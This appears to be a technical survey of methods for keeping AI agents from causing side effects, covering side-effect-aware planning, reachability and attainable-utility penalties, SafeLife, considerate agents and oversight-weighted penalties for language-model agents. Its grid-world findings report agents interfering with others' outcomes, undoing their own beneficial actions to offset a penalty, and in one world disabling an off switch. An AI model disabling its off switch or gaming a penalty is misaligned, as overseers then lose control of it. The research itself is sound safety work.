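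The main example is a grid shared by a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck has to reach a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches. The animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route and cleans nothing, it blocks all three goals.

The truck can clean up to three cells. In one plan, it cleans cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new path. That plan has one goal side effect (the wood) and two policy side effects (the wood and the raccoon's old path). Klassen and McIlraith point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* that saving all three goals would require cleaning four cells.

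To compare such plans, the designer supplies a list H of pairs, each made up of a possible future goal G′ and the agent *i* that might pursue it. Each pair has a weight *w*. The score of a plan π is

Σ *w*(G′, *i*) · 1[agent *i* cannot reach G′ after π]

where the sum runs over H and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that agent *i* acts next and wants G′, a goal-preserving plan minimises the chance of having blocked whoever comes next. The weights can also express how much each goal matters, even if nobody is likely to pursue it. The score for policies has the same form, with a policy in place of the agent.

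This measure gives a better answer in the disk example. Suppose H contains the owner's possible goal of reading the folder later, from either the disk or the backup. Deleting the folder immediately blocks that goal and scores 1, while backing it up first scores 0. If H instead contains the owner's habit of opening the folder from the disk, both plans score 1 because both remove the folder from the disk.

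### From side effects to action costs

The planner does not need a special search method for these scores. Klassen and colleagues build on the *collect* and *forgo* actions with which Keyder and Geffner turned soft goals into action costs. In that setting, the utility *u*(π) of a plan is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost *c*(π) of its actions. The translated plan pays for its ordinary actions and for each soft goal it forgoes, so its cost is

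*c*(π) + (value of the soft goals that fail)
= *c*(π) + (value of all soft goals) − (value of those that hold)
= (value of all soft goals) − *u*(π)

The total value of all soft goals is the same for every plan, so the translated plan with the lowest cost also has the highest utility. Keyder and Geffner showed that a similar translation works for penalties, such as a deduction of 10 from a plan's utility if two conditions are both true at the end.

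On problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition, an ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the translated versions. Gamer, which won the track for optimal planning with soft goals, had solved 71 of the originals using its built-in support for such goals. Among planners that do not guarantee the best plan, LAMA found or tied for the best plan on 97 of 110 translated problems, compared with 34 for the best planner with built-in support.

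To find a fluent-preserving plan, Klassen and colleagues treat the starting value of every fluent outside the goal as a soft goal. The translation has four parts:

1. Each ordinary action gets an extra precondition, that a new fluent *ended* is false.
2. A new action, *end*, is possible once the original goal is true. It makes *ended* true, so no ordinary action can follow it.
3. Each fluent *f* outside the goal gets two bookkeeping actions. ✓*f* is free and is possible only if *f* has its starting value. ×*f* costs 1 and is possible only if *f* has changed. Both require *ended*, and both make a new fluent, *noted-f*, true.
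4. The new goal requires *ended* and every *noted-f*.

All other actions are free. The two ways of freeing the disk space become:

| Translated plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| delete, *end*, ×*on-disk*, ✓*backed-up* | 1 |
| back up, delete, *end*, ×*on-disk*, ×*backed-up* | 2 |

A plan with *n* fluents to record could take the bookkeeping actions in *n*! orders, all equally good. Klassen and colleagues again follow Keyder and Geffner and fix one order in advance, so the planner doesn't have to search through the alternatives.

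The policy-preserving version has a pair of bookkeeping actions for each plan that another agent might follow. The translator uses regression to find the conditions under which the plan's last action would reach the agent's goal, then the last two actions, and so on. The free action is possible if any of these conditions holds or the goal is already true, so the other agent can join its old plan partway through.

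Protecting goals is harder, because the planner has to discover whether some route to each goal still exists. Klassen and colleagues make the planner find those routes itself, as part of one long plan:

1. The acting agent achieves its own goal.
2. An action called *clone* copies the value of every original fluent and ends the acting agent's turn.
3. A *reset* action restores the copied state and gives the turn to an agent in H.
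4. That agent's actions are free. If it reaches the protected goal, the planner can record this with a free ✓ action. Otherwise the planner records a loss with a × action, which costs the weight of the goal.
5. The planner repeats the reset and the attempt for each remaining pair in H.

In the wildlife example, the truck first drives to the factory, cleaning three cells on the way. After *clone*, the beaver walks to the tree and the planner records a success. After a reset, the planner adds a cost of 1 for the wood. After another reset, the raccoon walks to the fountain. The plan's score is its total cost, 1. An earlier version by Klassen and McIlraith kept a separate copy of the whole state for every protected goal, so three goals would have needed four versions of each fluent instead of two.

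A planner can use the × action in this translation without proving that the goal is out of reach, so it may incur the action's cost simply because it failed to find a route to the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the true score is never higher than the cost of the translated plan, and that the two are equal when the plan is optimal. A planner that stops early can therefore overstate the damage to the listed goals but cannot understate it.

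### Results in four domains

Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on the wildlife problem and on adapted versions of three competition domains. In *zenotravel*, aircraft carry passengers. In *floortile*, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on painted ones. In *storage*, hoists move crates. They chose domains in which agents could seriously get in each other's way. They set all the weights to 1 and used LM-Cut, a planner that finds optimal plans, for every translation except the goal-preserving one, whose *clone* and *reset* actions it does not support. For that translation, they ran LAMA to completion.

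The table leaves out the six problems in which no method blocked a protected goal. Planning times are in seconds and exclude translation time.

| Problem (protected goals) | Blocked: ordinary plan | Blocked: fluent-preserving | Blocked: goal-preserving | Time: ordinary | Time: fluent-preserving | Time: goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife (3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
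| floortile-a (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 56.4 |
| floortile-c (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 97.2 |
| storage-c (4) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| storage-c2 (4) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| storage-c3 (4) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 163.5 | 53.7 |

Changing fewer facts, or fluents, did not reliably protect other agents. In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17 but still blocked all three animal goals. In floortile-a, it changed 2 instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

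Policy-preserving planning made the largest difference. The ten problems, leaving out two enlarged copies of storage-c, contained 52 plans that other agents might follow. Ordinary planning broke 40 of them, fluent-preserving planning 33 and policy-preserving planning 11. Ordinary planning blocked only 6 of the 27 protected goals, so goal-preserving planning, which blocked 1, had less room to improve. Klassen and colleagues warn against reading much into such counts, which depend heavily on how many actions in a domain are irreversible and on how closely the agents' goals interact.

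Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, and irrelevant objects made it much slower. Storage-c2 adds one extra copy of every object in storage-c other than the agents, and storage-c3 adds two. The side-effect counts did not change and ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but fluent-preserving planning went from 7 seconds in storage-c to 163.5 in storage-c3. Translation time rose from about 1 second to about 50 because the program wrote out every combination of objects before translating. Klassen and colleagues suggested translating the PDDL description directly, as LCC later did for hard constraints.

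### A price that the goal always outweighs

The designer of such a planner specifies goals and weights, and the planner computes the consequences, so the method is as declarative as a PDDL3 constraint, but it does not forbid anything. The truck gives up the beaver's wood because it has no better plan. If it could not clean at all, it would still drive to the factory and block all three goals, whereas an agent under `dont-disturb` would refuse. A designer who wants a refusal can remove the × action for a particular goal, so that the planner can finish only if that goal is still reachable.

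Klassen and McIlraith suggest another way to catch tasks that an agent should turn down. Some side effects occur in every plan for a goal. To guide their search, planners already compute landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point. If a landmark is unsafe, the agent has a reason not to pursue the goal at all.

The planner will also take any number of extra steps to avoid a single side effect, because ordinary actions have zero cost in the translated problem. A designer could restore these costs, as in Keyder and Geffner's original translation, but would then have to decide how many extra steps the planner should take to avoid blocking a goal.

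### What the score leaves out

Someone has to supply H, the set of protected goals. It could in principle contain every possible goal, but a problem with *n* fluents has 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets of fluents that could each be a goal. Klassen and McIlraith expect that an agent could often learn the likely goals from experience, since many recur, as when library visitors usually want to borrow a book. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disrupt the environment further by protecting the goals on its list, and block goals that are missing from it.

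The total also doesn't reflect who bears the loss. The truck can clean a different set of three cells that saves both of the beaver's goals and none of the raccoon's. This plan blocks as many goals as the earlier one and breaks fewer of the animals' existing plans. The group has since worked on fairness outside planning. Klassen's publications page, *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*, includes 2024 papers on judging fairness over time and on AI systems that reflect different people's values at different times. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) connects consideration for other agents to pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI that serves people with differing values.

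Other agents act only after the plan has finished, and the planner tests each of their goals separately from the same state. If a robot leaves only one of two eggs in the kitchen, its score is still 0 because either of two roommates could fry the remaining egg, even though they can no longer both fry one. A goal that now takes more time or effort to reach also counts as intact.

The score also doesn't count damage that the agent repairs before the end. Klassen and McIlraith describe an agent that leaves the house door open while it buys groceries and locks the door when it returns. They define a measure that adds up the distance from the starting state after every action, but leave computing it to future work. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) instead adds to PDDL a count of the dangers the plan has triggered so far. This count includes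 dangers that have passed, but whoever writes the problem description has to specify what counts as a danger.

Missing fluents are a problem for these planners, as they are for any rule or penalty. Klassen and McIlraith observe that a designer who forgot to mention the vase in the goal may well have left it out of the vocabulary too. Models learned from data may include more of these forgotten facts, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete goals may then become a more serious problem for planners.

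Planners that protect other agents' options have an advantage over two well-known reward penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which protect the acting agent's own future abilities. If a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it, so these penalties may not discourage the action even though a shorter agent can no longer reach the object.

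### Changes to what people believe

In the disk example, the goal-preserving planner treats the folder as safe because the owner could open the backup through some sequence of actions. But the owner may not know the backup exists. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes to agents' knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. An AI system can create a false belief by misinforming someone or by changing the world without their noticing, and it can create ignorance by moving things. It can even do harm by creating a true belief, for example by giving away a surprise party.

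They tested a remedy on a reinforcement learner, a robot cooking in a kitchen that a person will use next. On its last step, the robot receives an additional reward of

γ · α<sub>2</sub> · E[*V*(*h*, *s*)]

where *s* is the state it leaves behind, *h* is what the person has observed, *V* is the return the person can then expect, and α<sub>2</sub> sets how much this counts. The expectation covers the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. Including *h* matters because the person acts on what they have seen, which may differ from what is true.

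The table shows how much return the person lost after each kind of robot had used the kitchen.

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot accounts for what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants dishes, will check both cupboards | 7 | 1 or less* | 0 |
| Person wants utensils, will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants dishes, will check one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
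| Floor is wet, and the robot may knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open cupboard would reveal food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

\* The exact figure is 0.

The robot that ignored the person put everything in the nearest cupboard. The robot that accounted for the person's observations spent four extra steps putting each item back where the person expected it, walked around the warning sign and closed the cupboard on the expired food. In these small demonstrations, the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the robot had the same kind of advance information that H gives a planner. The reward also discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected return.

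A planner can handle beliefs directly if they are fluents. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith used an existing translator to turn statements such as "Bob believes the door is locked" into ordinary fluents. They then automatically generated preferences about beliefs, for example that every agent should believe the truth about every fact, and converted them into action costs using Keyder and Geffner's method.

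In one test problem, eight agents could move around and make announcements, some of them false. With no preferences, LAMA found a plan of 4 actions in 31 seconds. With preferences for true beliefs, it found a plan of 19 actions in 61 seconds that satisfied 63 of the 128 preferences. No plan could have satisfied more than 64, because an agent cannot believe both a statement and its opposite. However, each agent starts with a secret, so a planner can increase the number of true beliefs by spreading secrets. Klassen and colleagues had listed disclosing private information among the harmful ways of creating a true belief.

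## Reward penalties for impact on the environment

A goal-preserving planner works from an action model and a list of goals to protect. A reinforcement learner usually starts with neither, so its designer needs a measure of damage that applies in any environment. Krakovna and colleagues build such a measure from two parts. At each step, the agent receives the reward

*r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) − β · *d*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *s*′<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

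Here *s*′ is the baseline, the state with which the agent's actual state is compared. The deviation measure *d* gives how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the penalty weight β sets how much this deviation counts against the task.

They preferred a penalty because research on safe exploration often requires that the agent be able to return to its starting state, which would forbid making the omelette. Turning that rule into a penalty solves only part of the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the agent loses a fixed amount whenever it cannot return to its starting state, it receives the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once the task requires one irreversible action, the agent has no reason to avoid others. A useful penalty therefore needs a well-chosen baseline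 and deviation measure.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, which works well when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the customer's food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

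The inaction baseline, *s*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>(0)</sup>, is the state the world would be in at time *t* if the agent had done nothing since the start. Doing nothing means repeating a noop, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for the missing dish.

This baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt.

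The stepwise inaction baseline, *s*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>(*t*−1)</sup>, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, in the same step as it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Comparing states only one step apart misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two inaction rollouts, the sequences of states that would follow from the actual state and from the baseline if the agent did nothing from now on. The state *k* steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ<sup>*k*</sup>, so a later breakage still counts, but less than an immediate one.

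Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the result is compared with that crash. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add that the agent might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

### Deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

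*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>π</sub> E[ γ<sub>*r*</sub><sup>*N*</sup> ]

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is a discount factor. If γ<sub>*r*</sub> is 1, *R* is the probability that the agent ever gets there under the best policy. If γ<sub>*r*</sub> is below 1, *R* also falls as the journey gets longer. They compare three deviation measures:

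- **Unreachability** is 1 − *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>; *s*′<sub>*t*</sub>), the difficulty of getting from the present state to the baseline.
- **Relative reachability** is (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′<sub>*t*</sub>; *s*) − *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>; *s*), 0). It takes every state *s* in turn, asks how much harder that state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the losses.
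- **Attainable utility** is the average of |*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*′<sub>*t*</sub>) − *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)| over a set of auxiliary reward functions, where *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the highest return the agent could earn if function *i* were its task.

The disk example shows how they differ. From the starting state, the agent can reach four states: the starting state itself and the three in the table. Suppose γ<sub>*r*</sub> is 1 and the baseline is the starting state. In the last column, the agent also has an action, *recover*, that copies the folder from the backup to the disk and fills the space again.

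| State | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Relative reachability with *recover* |
|---|---|---|---|
| backed up, not deleted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| deleted without a backup | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| backed up, then deleted | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Unreachability is 1 in every case. The agent has no action that erases a backup, so it can't return to the starting state after making one, just as it can't after deleting the only copy. Relative reachability counts making a backup as a smaller change. Without *recover*, though, it gives both deletions 0.75, because each leaves the agent with one reachable state out of four, so an agent that frees the space has no reason to make a backup first. With *recover*, the backed-up deletion drops to 0.5, and β determines whether the difference justifies five more steps.

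Attainable utility could distinguish the two deletions even without *recover*, but only if someone includes a suitable auxiliary function. For example, if a function gives a reward of 1 for reaching a state in which a copy exists, deleting the only copy lowers the function's attainable value from 1 to 0, while deleting a copy that has a backup leaves it at 1.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated magnitude insensitivity, their name for the weakness of unreachability, with an example in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent could then push it back, but would end up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the short one. The relative reachability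 penalty is higher for the short route, because a box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

### What the grid-world experiment found

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices with tabular Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

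| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 for relative reachability and attainable utility; no interference with unreachability | near 1 for all | near 1 for all |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | good for all | 0 for discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability | good for all |
| Box | 0 | 0 for unreachability, near 1 for the others | same | same |

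Unreachability avoids interference in the sushi world only because the starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. With the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty. It leads to offsetting again if the designer penalises gains in reachability as well as losses.

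An agent with no penalty already does well in the sushi and vase worlds, so these worlds test whether a penalty introduces new bad behaviour. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do.

The results also depend on information that a designer would not normally have. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and keeping the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a measure of the designer's true preferences, including safety, that is hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. A score near 1 therefore shows only that a suitable weight exists. The failures are more convincing, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked.

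The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen after a noop, which the inaction and stepwise baselines require. It tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a grid world. Other methods estimate from experience whether an action is reversible.

In a fourth world, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted both losses and gains. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from making improvements.

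### Rewards for future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a penalty from an assumption about why side effects matter, which is that someone may want the agent to do another task in the same environment afterwards. The agent receives an extra reward for its ability to do so:

β · *D*(*s*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) · E[ γ<sup>*N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)</sup> ]

Each possible future task *i* is to reach a particular goal state. *F*(*i*) is the probability of that task, and *N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal state from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues made all goal states equally likely, so the designer doesn't have to list any. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

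This reward leads to interference, since the agent can do future tasks with the sushi only if nobody eats it. The paper's formal test sets the reward for the current task to zero and checks whether any policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent earns credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the larger of the two agents' step counts replaces *N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) in the formula. The real agent therefore gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. They proved that, with this change, no policy in a deterministic environment earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. In such environments, the method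 creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

They tested it on five grid worlds. The vase now stands on the shortest path to the goal, and two new worlds have boxes blocking the way to coins, which disappear when the agent collects them. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in the sushi world and of side effects in the others.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
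|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return helped only where the task needed no irreversible action. The exact future-task method with a baseline avoided all damage in the worlds small enough for it to run. The neural network, which estimates how quickly the agent could reach any goal, could run in the largest world but allowed about a third of the damage there.

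These agents had less outside help than those in the 2018 experiment. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β at which the agents still earned their full task reward, or 90% of it with the neural network, so they did not need a hidden measure of safety. The agents also estimated the effects of noops from their own experience rather than using a perfect model.

The paper recommends against the stepwise baseline because it can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage that its own earlier action would cause. For example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and once it opens the door, the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise penalty uses rollouts to predict the breakage and penalizes the agent when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is what would happen by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the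 door. If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, the vase is intact in the comparison, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

However, a baseline that runs from the start is the inaction baseline. It led to offsetting in the 2018 vase world, and none of the 2020 worlds tests for offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo the effects of the agent's own actions. The baseline rewards both, although the designer wants only the first.

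### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that side-effect research had generally stayed in simple grid worlds, where an agent can often keep a table of values for every state. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. It extends Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns have no effect on the reward but break easily. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

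The side-effect score measures how far green cells would have to move to turn the arrangement left after the agent has acted into the one that would have existed without it. Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing. A designer who used it in training would tell the agent which damage to avoid.

In training, some agents received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners, these agents preferred destroying the spawners to letting new patterns grow, which is the same interference as in the sushi world. With large penalties, agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks.

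Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead. With β for the penalty weight, the agent's reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (β/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, noop)|

where *n* is the number of auxiliary reward functions and *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the best return the agent could get from function *i* if it took action *a* first. Earlier versions used many random functions. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used one. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning *Q* for this function before it began training with the penalty.

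The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The auxiliary reward had nothing to do with the green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces what the agent could achieve under a wide range of reward functions, so almost any function can be used to detect the damage. This would explain why nobody had to pick a suitable function, as in the disk example. It doesn't explain why four or eight functions worked worse than one, a result that surprised them.

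An agent penalized for differences from the starting state caused less damage than one using AUP in two of the tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward. With spawners, it usually earned no reward.

Most of these figures come from testing agents on the same sets of eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO when every episode took place on a new level. Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task first. When they raised it much further, the agent stopped moving. AUP does not prevent damage during training, because it affects only what the agent learns to do.

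### Other agents' welfare

Relative reachability, future-task rewards and AUP all measure what the acting agent itself could do next. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for the prospects of whoever uses the environment afterwards. On its last step, the agent receives

α<sub>1</sub> · *r*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ · α<sub>2</sub> · *F*(*s*′)

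where *r*<sub>1</sub> is its own reward, *s*′ is the state it leaves behind, and the "caring coefficients" α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> balance its interests against those of others. *F* can be the return that others can expect on average, or the lowest return among the possibilities the agent considers. In a third version, the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start, so it has a reason to avoid harm but not to volunteer help.

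In a kitchen, they compared the average version with an agent that considers the same future tasks but assumes it will do them itself. Each table cell gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next agent.

| Added reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
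| others' future tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, it doesn't matter whose future the agent considers, because the two agents have the same abilities and closing the fridge preserves the ingredients for either. In the peanut case, the next cook has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, which takes two steps, but an agent that considers only its own future does just the one cleaning step it would need. In the salt case, a tall agent that plans for its own return may put the salt on a high shelf, so a shorter cook must take an extra step. In the cookies case, the agents turn on the oven for the next cook.

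More concern for others did not always produce a better total. In another grid world, two agents each had to make a box, one after the other. With a high α<sub>2</sub>, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, and lost more by doing so than the second agent gained.

An earlier version of the work, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also had two agents working at the same time and sharing one key. A selfish agent kept the key and scored −24, which left the other with −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the other's by 90, to −33, so it was worthwhile for any α<sub>2</sub> above 1/90. Letting the other agent use the key first lowered the first agent's score by 8 more and raised the other's by 8, so the first agent did this only if α<sub>2</sub> was above 1. A designer could work out these thresholds because the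 problem was small and both agents' rewards were known.

In other cases, the designer has to supply a probability distribution over what other agents value, and if it is wrong, the agent may do harm. The agents' rewards may also be on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. An agent may also put off finishing its task to postpone the penalty for an outcome that is bad for others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will always finish if rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

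### Penalties for language-model agents

Research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly been evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Some researchers replace real tools with simulated ones to see what risky actions an agent takes, and others test whether a model can recognise a risky sequence of actions. Few have turned these measurements into a penalty.

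One exception is the work of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who adapted AUP for use when an agent chooses an action, with no change to its training. The agent gives each candidate action *a* a utility *U*(*s*, *a*), and several weaker models, called overseers, give it scores *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*). The system then picks the action with the highest value of

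*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default action. This has the form of the AUP penalty, with the overseers' scores in place of attainable returns. The weight λ<sub>*t*</sub> changes after every action:

λ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = λ<sub>*t*</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − α)

Here ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average harm the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. The system becomes more cautious when harm exceeds α, and gradually less cautious when its actions are harmless. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm stays below α plus an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, whatever situations arise. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, a default action that is always harmless, and overseers whose scores separate every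 other action from the default.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with human annotations of unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers for matters such as honesty and fairness. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
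| no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about two-fifths of its violations without losing reward, but stricter targets reduced its reward. In an adversarial test on coding tasks, the rate of harmful outcomes also stayed close to the target.

This method does not need a penalty weight fixed in advance, but it has to observe harm to adjust the weight. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and, in separate calls, counted violations using the benchmark's categories. The default was the action with the fewest violations. The system therefore relied on a description of harm, which AUP in SafeLife did not use. Overman and Bayati caution that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring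 individual actions as well.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) returns to a constraint, whereas future-task rewards and AUP add a reward. The agent pursues its objective only within a limit on harm to others.

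## How to tell which actions can be undone

Penalties such as relative reachability depend on which states an agent can still reach, and a planner needs the same information to obey a rule against permanent loss. A designer can derive it from an action model, let the agent learn it from experience, or have people declare it for each action. If the model is inaccurate, what the designer derives from it may be wrong. Learning doesn't require a model, but the agent may have to cause damage to learn. Declarations can cover tools that nobody has modelled, but people can get them wrong.

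### Deriving an inverse plan

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for determining which actions can be undone. An action *a* is reversible in a set of states *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* is possible, some sequence of actions leads from the result of *a* back to exactly *s*. If the same sequence works in all of these states, *a* is uniformly reversible and the sequence is its reverse plan. If *S* contains every state, *a* is universally reversible.

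In the disk example, whether *delete* is reversible depends on the choice of *S*. Suppose the agent again has the *recover* action, which restores the folder from its backup. *Delete* is then reversible in states where a backup exists and the space is not yet free, with *recover* as its reverse plan. In states without a backup, no sequence of actions brings the folder back.

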